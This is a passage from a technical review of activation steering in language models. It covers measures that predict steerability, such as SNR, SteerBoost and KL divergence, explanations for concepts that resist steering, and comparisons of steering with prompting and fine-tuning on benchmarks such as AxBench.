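The format of the responses could also be the cause. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering on multiple-choice questions carried over to written responses for only one of three behaviors. These are the average scores for the target behavior in free text:

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
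| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering can increase or decrease sycophancy as intended. It can reduce refusal but not increase it, and it increases hallucination in both directions. A measure that predicts the multiple-choice results for refusal and hallucination could easily fail on the free-form results. In 12 of 288 matched sets of three responses, at least one response had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets were from Llama 3.1, seven when steering away from refusal and five when steering toward hallucination.

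Steering success also depends on the writing task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors from examples of writing styles and used them to steer summaries and emails. Steering worked much better for some styles than for others, and it could become less effective when they applied the vectors to these new tasks. Separation and consistency describe only the texts used to build the vector, so they can't reflect this loss.

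Vectors built from prompts, like Bas and Novak's, may also partly represent the instruction rather than the behavior. Braun found that instructions can make difference vectors more consistent without improving steering. If some of the 50 behaviors have more distinctive instructions than others, the distance between activations may largely reflect that difference in instructions.

### A reanalysis that would settle it

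Bas and Novak could resolve most of these questions using the same 50 behaviors. They would compute vector length, SNR, d' and direction consistency from the activations, and have GPT-4.1 score unsteered answers to the test questions. The outcome to predict would be the change in trait score when all vectors are rescaled to the same length. They should also report the largest change at which the text stays coherent, since one steering strength will not suit every behavior.

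The correlations should be computed within each category as well as across all 50 behaviors. Public figures averaged only 51.4 with steering, but their examples may be easy to tell apart. That would lower the overall correlation even if separation ranked the behaviors correctly within every category.

Using the same vectors on questions with two answers would test whether the response format caused the original null result. If SNR predicted the logit shift but not the change in judged text, the format would be the cause. If it predicted both, the null result came from how separation or success were measured. If it predicted neither, the earlier successes would probably depend on the particular datasets or on building vectors from answer letters.

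Until someone does this, the null result is weak evidence against SNR and consistency, because Bas and Novak probably tested neither. There is also no good evidence that either measure works in free text.

### Predicting the outcome from a few steered tokens

In June 2026, Fan and colleagues introduced SteerBoost, a classifier they trained on ASTEER. It uses the first few tokens the steered model generates to predict whether the full response will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Unlike SNR or direction consistency, SteerBoost requires someone to build a vector, choose a strength and start generating text before it can make a prediction.

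The steered model generates up to six tokens. The unsteered model then processes the prompt followed by those tokens. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference between the activations must come from steering. Fan and colleagues compare the activations at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 in seven layers, from the steered layer to 15 layers after it.

At the steered layer, the difference is exactly λs, since nothing before it has changed. Later layers can amplify, shrink or rotate this difference. Four features describe the result, where h is the unsteered activation and h̃ the steered one:

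- deviation alignment, cos(h̃ − h, s), is how closely the change follows the steering vector;
- steering affinity, cos(h̃, s), is how closely the steered activation itself points along the vector;
- deviation norm, |h̃ − h|, is the size of the change;
- directional similarity, cos(h̃, h), is how much of the original direction remains.

For example, suppose s points along (1, 0), and at some later layer h is (1, 3) and h̃ is (4, 4). The change is (3, 1), so the deviation norm is 3.16. Deviation alignment is 3/3.16 = 0.95, which means the change still points mostly along s. Steering affinity is 0.71 and directional similarity is 0.89.

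Other features measure how these quantities change from the first token to later ones. The last two are the steering strength and the length of the steering vector, neither of which requires a trial.

The classifier is a set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Fan and colleagues trained it on 120 concepts, then tested it on new prompts for those concepts and on the 30 concepts left out of training.

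### Macro-F1

Accuracy would be a misleading score here because successes are much rarer than failures. Fan and colleagues use macro-F1 instead, which gives each outcome equal weight. For each outcome, precision is the share of predictions of that outcome that are right, and recall is the share of actual cases that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

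Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the outcomes. These are invented predictions for 100 responses:

| Actual outcome | Predicted under-steered | Predicted successful | Predicted over-steered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-steered (40) | 29 | 9 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Successful (20) | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Over-steered (40) | 1 | 3 | 36 | 0.90 |

The classifier predicts success 24 times and is right 12 times, for a precision of 0.50. It finds 12 of the 20 successes, for a recall of 0.60, so F1 for success is 0.55. Macro-F1 is (0.76 + 0.55 + 0.90)/3 = 0.74, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing, but this average is higher than the F1 for success because the other two classes are predicted more accurately.

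SteerBoost makes similar errors. It catches 87% to 93% of over-steered responses and 68% to 77% of under-steered ones, but it mislabels 20% to 37% of successful responses as under-steered. Early activations are therefore more useful for predicting that a response will become incoherent than for predicting whether weak steering will be enough.

### Known and unseen concepts

For difference-of-means vectors, macro-F1 is about 0.8 on concepts from the training set and about 0.7 on unseen ones. The table also shows the scores when the classifier uses only some of the features:

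| Model | Concepts | All features | Four comparison features | Strength and vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Known | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unseen | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Known | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Unseen | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Known | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unseen | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The features in the last column contain no information from the trial, yet on known concepts in Llama the classifier scores almost as well with them as with the full set. This may be because every concept's vector has its own length, so the classifier can learn which strengths worked for the concept with that length. That doesn't help with new concepts, where the scores are 0.14 to 0.16 lower.

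Scores from the comparison features drop much less on unseen concepts, so the trial contributes most there. On Qwen and Gemma, these features do slightly better alone than combined with all the others, so the classifier's more complex inputs add little to the 0.7 result. Probe vectors are somewhat harder to predict, with scores of 0.68 to 0.74 on known concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen ones.

Deviation alignment and steering affinity are the most informative features. After later layers have processed the change, its direction matters more than its size. Importance, measured by how much the features improve the trees' decisions, is spread fairly evenly across layers, but the first two tokens account for over 75% of it. These totals understate the role of strength because it is a single feature compared with groups of many. Averaged per feature, strength matters considerably more for difference-of-means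 vectors.

A simpler alternative is a linear classifier that takes one steered activation as input. With the best token and layer, it is competitive with SteerBoost on known concepts and outperforms it for probe vectors. But it loses 9 to 13 points out of 100 on unseen concepts, and the best token and layer change between models and methods.

None of these scores measures how well SteerBoost ranks concepts by steerability, so a macro-F1 of 0.7 isn't comparable with a correlation of 0.7 between SNR and steerability. The test data mix very weak, suitable and very strong steering, so much of a classifier's score comes from recognizing extreme strengths. One could add up SteerBoost's predicted successes over many prompts and strengths to forecast steerability for a whole concept, but Fan and colleagues do not report how accurate this would be.

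### A cheaper search for the right strength

SteerBoost is more immediately useful for choosing a steering strength. For each prompt and concept, it uses the first few tokens to estimate the probability of success at each of the 45 strengths. The model then writes full responses at the most promising strengths, in order, until the judge accepts one.

With up to 20 full attempts per prompt, SteerBoost finds a successful strength about 98% as often as trying all 45, and it generates about 11% as many tokens, including the short trials. Much of that saving comes from stopping at the first success. Trying the strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping when one works uses a little over a quarter of the tokens of the full search. SteerBoost uses about 40% as many tokens as this simpler method.

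Generating the labeled responses for training took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and steering method. That is worthwhile for someone who plans to steer one model toward many concepts, but not for someone with a single concept in mind, who could just try several steering strengths. The published tests cover only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

### Entropy and KL divergence

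SteerBoost compares activations with the steering vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) instead applies two measures from information theory to the probabilities of the next token.

The normalized branching factor is roughly the number of tokens among which the model is choosing. At each step, it is the exponential of the entropy,

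B = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over the most probable tokens. Eight equally likely tokens give B = 8, and three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 2.8. Jafari and colleagues average B over the response. A collapse toward 1 means that the model has almost no choice left, as when it repeats itself.

A high branching factor can mean that the model has many sensible options or that its probabilities have flattened into noise. To distinguish these cases, Jafari and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

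KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

They apply the model's output layer to the steering vector itself to get q, the distribution over tokens that the vector favors. They do the same to the activations before and after steering, which gives p and p̂, and compute

difference = KL(p‖q) − KL(p̂‖q)

A positive value means steering moved the model toward the vector's vocabulary. Suppose the only two tokens are "church" and "weather", and the vector assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If steering raises the model's probability of "church" from 10% to 40%, the divergence falls from 1.15 to 0.38, and the difference is 0.76.

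Two runs that steered Gemma-2-9B toward Christianity illustrate why Jafari and colleagues use both branching factor and KL difference. The branching factors were nearly identical, but the response with a clear KL difference scored 0.22 and the one without scored 0.11. The researchers picked these examples to make the point, so the examples don't test it.

For the test, they steered two Gemma 2 models toward nine concepts, including anger, London and weddings, starting from the prompt "I think". GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored every 30-token response for the presence of the concept and for coherence, and each judge's two scores were multiplied to give the outcome. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimated this outcome from the branching factor, the KL measures and the steering strength. It explained 47% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's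 scores and 54% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

The judges ranked the responses similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, but Gemini's scores averaged 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.22. Counting every response above a fixed score as a success would therefore give very different success rates depending on the judge.

Jafari and colleagues show that their signals can partly replace the judge once a response is complete. They conclude that the signals can predict success before the model has finished writing, but their experiment doesn't show this, because the features summarize all 30 tokens of each response. SteerBoost is much closer to a forecast, since it uses at most six tokens of a longer response.

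The 47% and 54% may also be too optimistic for new concepts. Jafari and colleagues did not use any experiment for both training and testing, but they do not report holding out whole concepts. The random forest could have trained on London at strengths 100 and 140 and been tested on London at 120. SteerBoost's scores fell on unseen concepts, and the random forest's could fall further because its data covers only nine concepts.

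A forecast based only on the vector can't predict how results will differ between steering methods. They steered Gemma-2-2B toward London with the same SAE vector in two ways, by adding it and by rotating the activations toward it without changing their length. The best score was 0.06 with addition and 0.24 with rotation.

Other work suggests that such signals depend on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cross-entropy, which measures how improbable a response's tokens are, for three steering methods. With two of them, cross-entropy was lowest near the best steering strength. With the third, this was true for compassion, but for honesty cross-entropy rose at higher strengths. Choosing the strength with the lowest cross-entropy would therefore work only in some cases.

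A more modest use of KL divergence is to identify steering attempts that will fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) measures the divergence between a model's unsteered and steered predictions at the first position during attempts to switch the model from one answer to another. Steering never produced the target answer when the divergence was 12 or more, and the divergence rose roughly linearly with steering strength.

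The procedure starts at strength 20. If the divergence there is 12 or more, it measures the divergence at one more strength, fits a line through the two points and retries at 80% of the strength where the line reaches 12. With divergences of 11 at strength 10 and 16 at strength 20, the line reaches 12 at strength 12, so the next attempt uses strength 9. For the switch from Hawaii to Oklahoma, the line is already above 12 at strength zero, at 13.69, so the procedure skips that pair. A divergence below 12 means that the model's predictions are still intact enough for steering to be worth trying, though it may still fail.

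## Why some concepts resist steering

A low SNR or direction consistency is a warning that a concept will be hard to steer, but not an explanation. The contrastive pairs may have given a poor estimate of a perfectly good direction, or the model may have no such direction to find. The explanations matter because they call for different remedies:

| Why steering might fail | More pairs | A better steering vector | A nonlinear method |
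|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation between texts hides the direction | Helps | Helps | Unnecessary |
| The pairs also differ in something else, such as the answer letter | No help | Helps | Unnecessary |
| The concept has no single direction | No help | Little help | May help |
| Training has not yet produced a usable direction | No help | No help | Helps only if the model has the concept in another form |
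| The model already shows the concept about as much as it can | No help | No help | No help |

"Nonlinear" here loosely means any method that changes different activations in different ways, instead of adding the same vector to all of them. The table omits another possibility, that later layers never turn a good vector into output.

### A simulation with a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction for sycophancy in a real model, so nobody can check how close a steering vector comes to it. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore made artificial activations in which they chose the direction themselves:

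x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ

Here v₀ is the concept's direction and the other vᵢ are the directions of unrelated features, all of length 1. In most runs there are 10 or 100 times as many features as dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, a crowding that researchers call superposition. Only k of the unrelated features are active in any one example. The positive and negative examples differ systematically only in α, which is Δ higher on average in the positive ones.

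From 400 pairs, they compute the usual steering vector s and measure how well it recovers the true direction:

π = (s · v₀) / |s|

This is the cosine similarity between s and v₀. Across 6,000 runs, they varied k from 20 to 120 and Δ from 0.2 to 1.8, along with the number of dimensions, the number of features and how much the features were allowed to overlap. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Measure | Recovery of the true direction | Active noise features | Overlap between features |
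|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.91 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Direction consistency | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.42 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as evidence that SNR predicts steerability in real models because it reflects how well the steering vector matches the true direction. The median correlation between SNR and recovery is 0.92 when only Δ and the random seed vary, so the result does not come from mixing different kinds of runs.

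However, a high correlation follows almost automatically from the way the simulation works. Let V be the total variance within each group and n the number of pairs. The squared length of s is then about Δ² + 2V/n, where the second term is noise that averaging has not removed. Dividing by 2V gives

SNR ≈ Δ²/(2V) + 1/n

and the share of the squared length that lies along v₀ is

π² ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + 2V/n) = 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

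With n fixed at 400, SNR nearly determines recovery. An SNR of 0.003 gives a π of about 0.41, and an SNR of 0.005 gives 0.71. The simulation therefore confirms that SNR measures how much noise is left in the average. It contains no language model, so it can't test whether better recovery leads to better steering.

The weak correlation with the number of active noise features (k) is partly due to the ranges tested. V is roughly proportional to k, so both k and Δ affect recovery through the ratio Δ²/V. But k varies only sixfold, while Δ² varies 81-fold. Noise features would have looked more important if k had varied more. They also contribute to poor recovery, so the two aren't rival explanations.

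The simulation's biggest limitation is that it assumes the concept is linear. A concept with no single direction would have no v₀ to recover, but one could still compute its SNR, which might well be low. A low SNR in a real model could therefore mean either that the concept's direction is hidden or that the concept has no single direction.

The simulated noise also has the same distribution in both groups, so it shrinks as the number of pairs grows. A run with a recovery of 0.71 at 400 pairs would reach about 0.95 at 4,000. Real behaviors don't seem to be limited by too few pairs in this way, since a vector from 250 pairs is nearly stable even in the hardest of Braun's datasets. Braun didn't measure whether steering improved with more pairs, but a vector that barely changes is unlikely to start working much better.

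The remaining possibility is that the average gives the wrong direction because the pairs differ in something besides the concept. The simulation rules this out by design.

### Answer letters and "yes"

In multiple-choice pairs, the most obvious unwanted difference is the answer letter. If the matching answer is A, the difference vector contains the concept plus whatever distinguishes A from B, and if it is B, the letter's contribution is reversed. The persona datasets add a second unwanted difference because their options are "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues balanced the training questions across all combinations of letter and word, which should cancel both effects in the average.

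Steering still worked much better for some combinations of answer letter and word than for others. On the dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal, steering was easier when the matching answer was B, and on one about self-awareness it was easier when the answer was A. Across datasets, "Yes" tended to be easier to steer toward than "No", but neither letter had a general advantage. Letter and word together explained a large share of the variance in steerability between questions on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

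Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. Suppose each unit of steering strength moves the logit difference by 0.5 toward the matching answer and by another 0.8 toward A, whichever answer matches. The slope is then 1.3 on questions where A matches and −0.3 on questions where B matches. If the two kinds are equally common, the average slope is 0.5, but half of the questions are anti-steerable. This would produce the two clusters of slopes found in many of the hard datasets.

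Many models prefer A even without steering. This preference adds the same amount to the logit difference at every steering strength, so it doesn't change the slope. Correcting for it would not remove steerability bias.

Answer letters could also make a linear concept appear to have no single direction. Suppose every difference vector is the sum of a concept direction of length 1 and a perpendicular letter component of length 3, whose sign depends on which letter matches. Over a balanced set, the letter components cancel, and the steering vector is exactly the concept direction. Yet direction consistency is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, close to the middle of the range in Braun's data. Computing consistency separately for each matching letter would reveal the problem, because in this example it would be 1 within each group.

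If answer letters cause the failures, balancing the pairs won't help, and the bias did persist in balanced data. A vector built from pairs without answer letters should then work better. But letters can't explain every failure, because steerability also varies widely between concepts in free text, which has no answer letters.

### Seven versions of the same vector

Braun argues that steering is unreliable because many behaviors have no single direction. Adding λs is reliable only if the same step turns any activation that lacks the behavior into one that has it. If agreeing with a user's politics and agreeing with their arithmetic required different steps, for example, a single sycophancy vector would suit neither well. A method that can take different steps from different starting points could fit such a behavior, but with only a few hundred pairs it might also fit noise.

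Braun reasons that the difference vectors should have similar directions and lengths for a constant step to work. Their lengths are similar enough, but their directions often are not. He concludes that the method is too simple for the way the model represents these behaviors.

Poor training prompts could produce the same disagreement, so Braun compared seven prompt versions. Four end with the answer, while the other three use an instruction or example answers to create the contrast. For those three, he recorded the activations just before the model would answer. He tested all the resulting vectors on the same plain questions.

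No version of the prompts was clearly the best, and across all datasets each one moved between 29% and 43% of examples the wrong way. These results fit a pattern in which every version fails on the same datasets. The problem therefore more likely lies in how the model represents the behavior than in the original prompts, and better training data probably wouldn't help.

Mostly the same datasets were easy or hard to steer with all seven prompt versions, even though the versions produced different vectors. Cosine similarities were 0.25 to 0.86 among versions with the answer, 0.32 to 0.44 among those without it, and as low as 0.07 between the two kinds. Braun points out that choosing an answer requires different computations from continuing after one, which may explain much of the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

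This is good evidence that the usual prompts are not the main problem. It is weaker evidence that the behaviors have no single direction, because even very different vectors can share a useful component. If two vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the same useful direction and nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is only 0.09, yet both would still steer the model in the same way. If the useful component is small for some behaviors, all seven vectors will steer them poorly, and a method that isolates that component might do much better.

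The seven versions also share the same model, layer and test questions. If a dataset's questions are a poor test of the behavior, changing the training prompt won't fix them.

The versions without an answer partly test the letter explanation. When an instruction replaced the answer, the difference vectors were too consistent to be dominated by a letter component that changed sign from question to question. Steering was still no more reliable, so removing the letters from the contrast is not enough. But the test questions still required the model to pick a letter or a word, so a bias could remain at that stage.

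The results for individual questions don't distinguish between the explanations either. Different versions often failed on different questions, which would happen if each vector captured a different part of a complex behavior, but also if one vector favored A and another favored B.

Tan and colleagues suggest a related explanation: the model may represent what people treat as one behavior as several, each with its own direction. Averaging two equally long directions at right angles gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, and averaging two equally long opposite directions gives zero. If so, someone could sort the questions into groups and use a different vector for each group. Tan and colleagues propose looking for such groups automatically but did not try it.

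They also point out that success on one kind of prompt is weak evidence for a single direction, because any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range. A true single direction should stay the same when the context changes. To test this, they inserted instructions for or against each behavior and built new vectors. The more two prompt versions differed in the unsteered logit difference, the less similar their vectors were, with correlations of −0.63 on Llama and −0.86 on Qwen. So the average direction depends on context, as Braun's explanation requires. But the instructions may also have changed what the pairs contrast, which would alter the vectors even if the behavior's own direction stayed fixed.

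A single vector trained with RePS can often make a model produce an exact word, so at least this kind of resistant concept doesn't need a nonlinear method. It is unknown whether a better vector could also steer the model on the hard multiple-choice behaviors.

Braun did not test a nonlinear method, so his own experiments don't settle his central prediction. He describes several more flexible methods that could test it, including MiMiC, which transforms the activations so that their mean and covariance match those of the positive examples. The change therefore depends on the starting activation. If MiMiC worked on the hardest datasets, where all seven vectors failed, that would be much stronger evidence for his prediction than the failures alone.

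Another option is to rotate activations toward the steering vector instead of adding it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* compares these approaches in theory and in seven language models. It finds that concepts lie mainly in the direction of the activations, not their length, although length affects how stable steering is. This is a reason to try rotation, but it doesn't show that rotation works for concepts that resist addition. The closest evidence is from the experiments by Jafari and colleagues, where rotation worked better than addition for one concept, London.

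### When a usable direction appears during training

A model could also resist steering because it hasn't been trained long enough. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) took copies of the 7-billion-parameter model CrystalCoder saved every 15,000 training steps, briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue so that it could follow instructions, and then steered it.

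Researchers tested six emotions: anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. They paired short scenarios that evoke each emotion with scenarios for other emotions. For happiness, one scenario was an unexpected compliment. They took the direction along which the pairs' normalized difference vectors varied most and added it to the top ten layers. ChatGPT rated how strongly the responses expressed the emotion.

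Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. Closely related concepts can therefore become steerable at different times, and some may not become steerable before training stops.

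During training, the model could be prompted to express anger before it could be steered toward it. The researchers conclude that steering requires the model to represent a concept in a linearly separable form, and that merely having the concept is not enough. Consistent with this, the activations showed little alignment with the anger direction at any layer before 48% of training, but alignment scores in the upper layers exceeded 0.8 after 68%.

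The pattern was similar for vectors for choosing correct answers on four reading and reasoning datasets. Steering lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, though on two of the datasets it raised accuracy only at the final checkpoint.

The timing is uncertain because the emotion experiments used the same steering strength, 40, for every checkpoint and concept. Activations may grow during training, and the best strength also varies between concepts, so a vector that seemed useless halfway through training might have worked at another strength. She et al. report that the most pronounced effects came at a strength of about 10 for the Crystal models and 3 for the Amber model, and did not investigate why. Searching for the best strength at each checkpoint would show how much of the sharp rise, and of the gap between anger and sadness, comes from using a fixed strength.

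The ratings may also exaggerate the trend. Each rating prompt included a steered response from the fully trained chat model as an example of a 10, so responses from later checkpoints could score higher because they resemble that example.

If the model lacks a usable direction for a concept, further training should help, but adding more pairs should not. The study supports the prediction about training for anger and fear, but it did not test whether more pairs or a better vector could have made the early checkpoints steerable. She and colleagues leave nonlinear methods to future work. Testing these methods would be especially informative at the stage when the model can express anger but steering has no effect. If they worked there, it would show that the concept was already available in a form that a single vector could not use.

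### Little room to move

Some concepts may resist steering only because the model already shows them strongly. Steering away from such a concept should still work, which distinguishes this case from one where the vector is bad.

A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain most of the low slopes in the multiple-choice surveys, because the logit difference has no upper limit and Tan and colleagues' slope also covers steering away from the behavior.

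Their closest evidence comes from applying a vector built for one prompt setting in another. They divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector built for the new setting. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings, with correlations of −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen. The relationship is weak and doesn't show what happens near a ceiling. A direct test would compare the effects of positive and negative steering on concepts with different starting scores.

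Some behaviors also appear to barely change whichever vector is used. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors and measured the changes in all 67 behaviors on their list. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behavior was measured, not on which one they were steering toward.

These results come from vectors meant for other behaviors, so they don't show how a behavior responds to its own vector. If the pattern carries over, better vectors would remove only part of the differences in steerability. The rest could come from behaviors already near their ceiling, from test prompts that give a behavior little chance to appear, or from a judge that gives nearly every response the same score.

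## Whether concepts that are hard to steer are hard to prompt or fine-tune

If a steering vector barely works, a user can prompt or fine-tune the model instead. Whether that is likely to help depends on whether concepts that are hard to steer are also hard to prompt or fine-tune. Most published comparisons measure which method scores higher on average, rather than whether the same concepts are hard for every method.

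### Equal averages, different concepts

These invented scores out of 100 show how little an average says about individual concepts. The table compares one set of steering results with three possible sets of prompting results:

| Concept | Steering | Prompting, case A | Prompting, case B | Prompting, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
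| 4 | 55 | 75 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 70 | 90 | 55 | 25 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Correlation with steering | – | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

In case A, prompting scores 20 points higher than steering on every concept, but the same concepts are hard for both methods. A forecast that ranks concepts by steerability would therefore also rank them by how well prompting works. In case C, the two methods have the same average score, but switching from steering to prompting raises the score for concept 1 from 10 to 55 and lowers the score for concept 5 from 70 to 25.

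Subtracting one method's score from the other's doesn't help either. A difference of zero can mean that both methods succeed or that both fail.

### Noise hides a real correlation

A concept's score depends partly on which test questions the researchers chose and on the model's random choices of words. Reliability measures how much of the variation between concepts is real. It is the correlation one would get by scoring the same concepts twice with fresh questions and fresh responses. If the noise in the two methods' scores is independent,

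observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of method 1 × reliability of method 2)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.42, or about 0.52. A reader unaware of the noise would conclude that the methods agree only moderately.

Reliability rises with the number of test questions. If a single response has a reliability of r, the average of k responses has a reliability of

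kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, five questions per concept give a reliability of 0.56, so a true correlation of 0.8 between two such scores would appear as 0.44. The observed correlation would be 0.27 with two questions per concept and 0.76 with 70.

Noise can also push the correlation up. If both methods are tested on the same few questions, and those questions happen to give a concept little chance to appear, both scores will be low for a reason unrelated to the concept. A judge that is too strict about one concept also lowers both scores.

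### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors. According to their text, they used Llama 3.1 8B for both. These are the average trait scores in the four categories for which they give numbers:

| Category | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | 2.9 |
| Misalignment | 71.3 | 69.4 | 1.9 |
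| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Steering does worst on public figures, where prompting does very well, and prompting does worst on misalignment. The rank correlation between their scores is −0.8, but that is close to meaningless with only four categories, especially since three of the prompting scores are within 1.2 points of each other.

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by saying that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A vector for Marie Curie, they argue, might change the style of an answer without bringing up her discovery of radium. But prompting the model scores 89.1, so it must have enough of this knowledge to satisfy the judge. Their claim therefore has to be that adding the vector doesn't make the model use what it knows.

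Another possible explanation is that steering fails on public figures because it damages the text, which would hurt any role that requires accuracy. Averaged over all trials, steering lowered coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Relevance fell to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. A judge can still rate rambling text as neurotic or manipulative, but a convincing imitation of Marie Curie needs coherent sentences and correct facts.

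Their own test of different steering strengths also fits the explanation poorly. Archetypes such as pirates and vegans reached some of the highest trait scores in that test, at modest strengths, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. In the final comparison, personality traits score almost 24 points higher than archetypes. Only public figures do badly in both tests. Whether archetypes or personality traits score higher evidently depends on the strength, so the low score for archetypes in the final comparison is weak evidence that they need knowledge a vector can't supply.

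To separate the two explanations, one could steer each behavior at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent, then compare roles that need many facts, such as public figures, with roles that mostly need a manner of speaking. If steering still worked much worse for public figures, the knowledge explanation would be much more convincing.

Results vary a lot between behaviors in the same category. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but 40 to 60 points lower on Marie Curie and on the role of a doctor. Among the style cues, steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting on capital letters. Some of these differences may come from the models as well as the methods, because the chart comparing steering with prompted Llama has a caption that lists Llama 2 70B as the baseline, which contradicts the text.

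Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as one of the three methods they compared across the 50 behaviors, but report no results for it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, a 2025 study of the Big Five traits, is less positive than Bas and Novak about steering personality. It found that the effect of steering vectors depended strongly on context and, citing earlier work, judged fine-tuning to be more reliable for broad changes.

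### Exact words are easy to prompt

Exact words are the clearest case of a concept that is hard to steer with a vector but easy to prompt. On the level 3 concepts of Xu and colleagues, difference-of-means vectors had almost no effect, while a prompt that states the concept scored 2.76 out of 4 on Gemma, 2.80 on Qwen and 2.42 on Llama. On Qwen, the prompt scored higher on these concepts than on the more abstract levels (2.46 and 2.54).

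Their published averages cover nine groups of eight concepts, one for each combination of area and level. That is enough for a rough rank correlation between steering and prompting. These are the Spearman correlations between the difference-of-means scores and the scores of two kinds of prompt:

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt with three example pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.05 | −0.33 |
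| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.63 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |

With nine groups, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero, and only one of the six does. The signs also differ between models. One reason is that the prompting scores vary little, from 1.89 to 3.15 for the prompt alone, so small errors can reorder the groups. Averaging over each group could also hide agreement about which of its eight concepts are hardest.

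### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the usual benchmark for comparing steering, prompting and fine-tuning. Its concepts come from the text descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2. Each of its main test sets has 500 concepts. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that include it, and 72 ordinary responses serve as negative examples.

The judge's grades for concept, relevance and fluency are each 0, 1 or 2. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

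3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent, relevant response that only partly shows the concept scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If the same response doesn't show the concept at all, it scores 0. These jumps make the score for a single concept noisy, because it rests on only five test instructions. Five others serve to choose the steering strength.

Averaged over concepts, prompting performed best and fine-tuning second best. Among the steering methods, one that trains its vector did best, and difference of means did much worse. These averages don't show whether the methods fail on the same concepts.

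Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on 500 concepts of the same kind and also measured side effects. The table gives their results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, as changes from the unsteered model on the 0–2 scales:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
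| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

LoRA expresses the concept more strongly than either prompt but follows the instruction less closely than the better prompt, so whether LoRA or prompting ranks higher depends on how much weight relevance gets. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompts without doing more damage across eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics and safety. Yang and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because of its cost.

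A language model wrote the better prompts, one per concept, while the template only inserted the concept into a fixed instruction. The gap between the two means that a concept can look hard to prompt because nobody has written a good prompt for it. Bas and Novak used a fixed template for all 50 behaviors.

### A trained vector succeeds where the average fails

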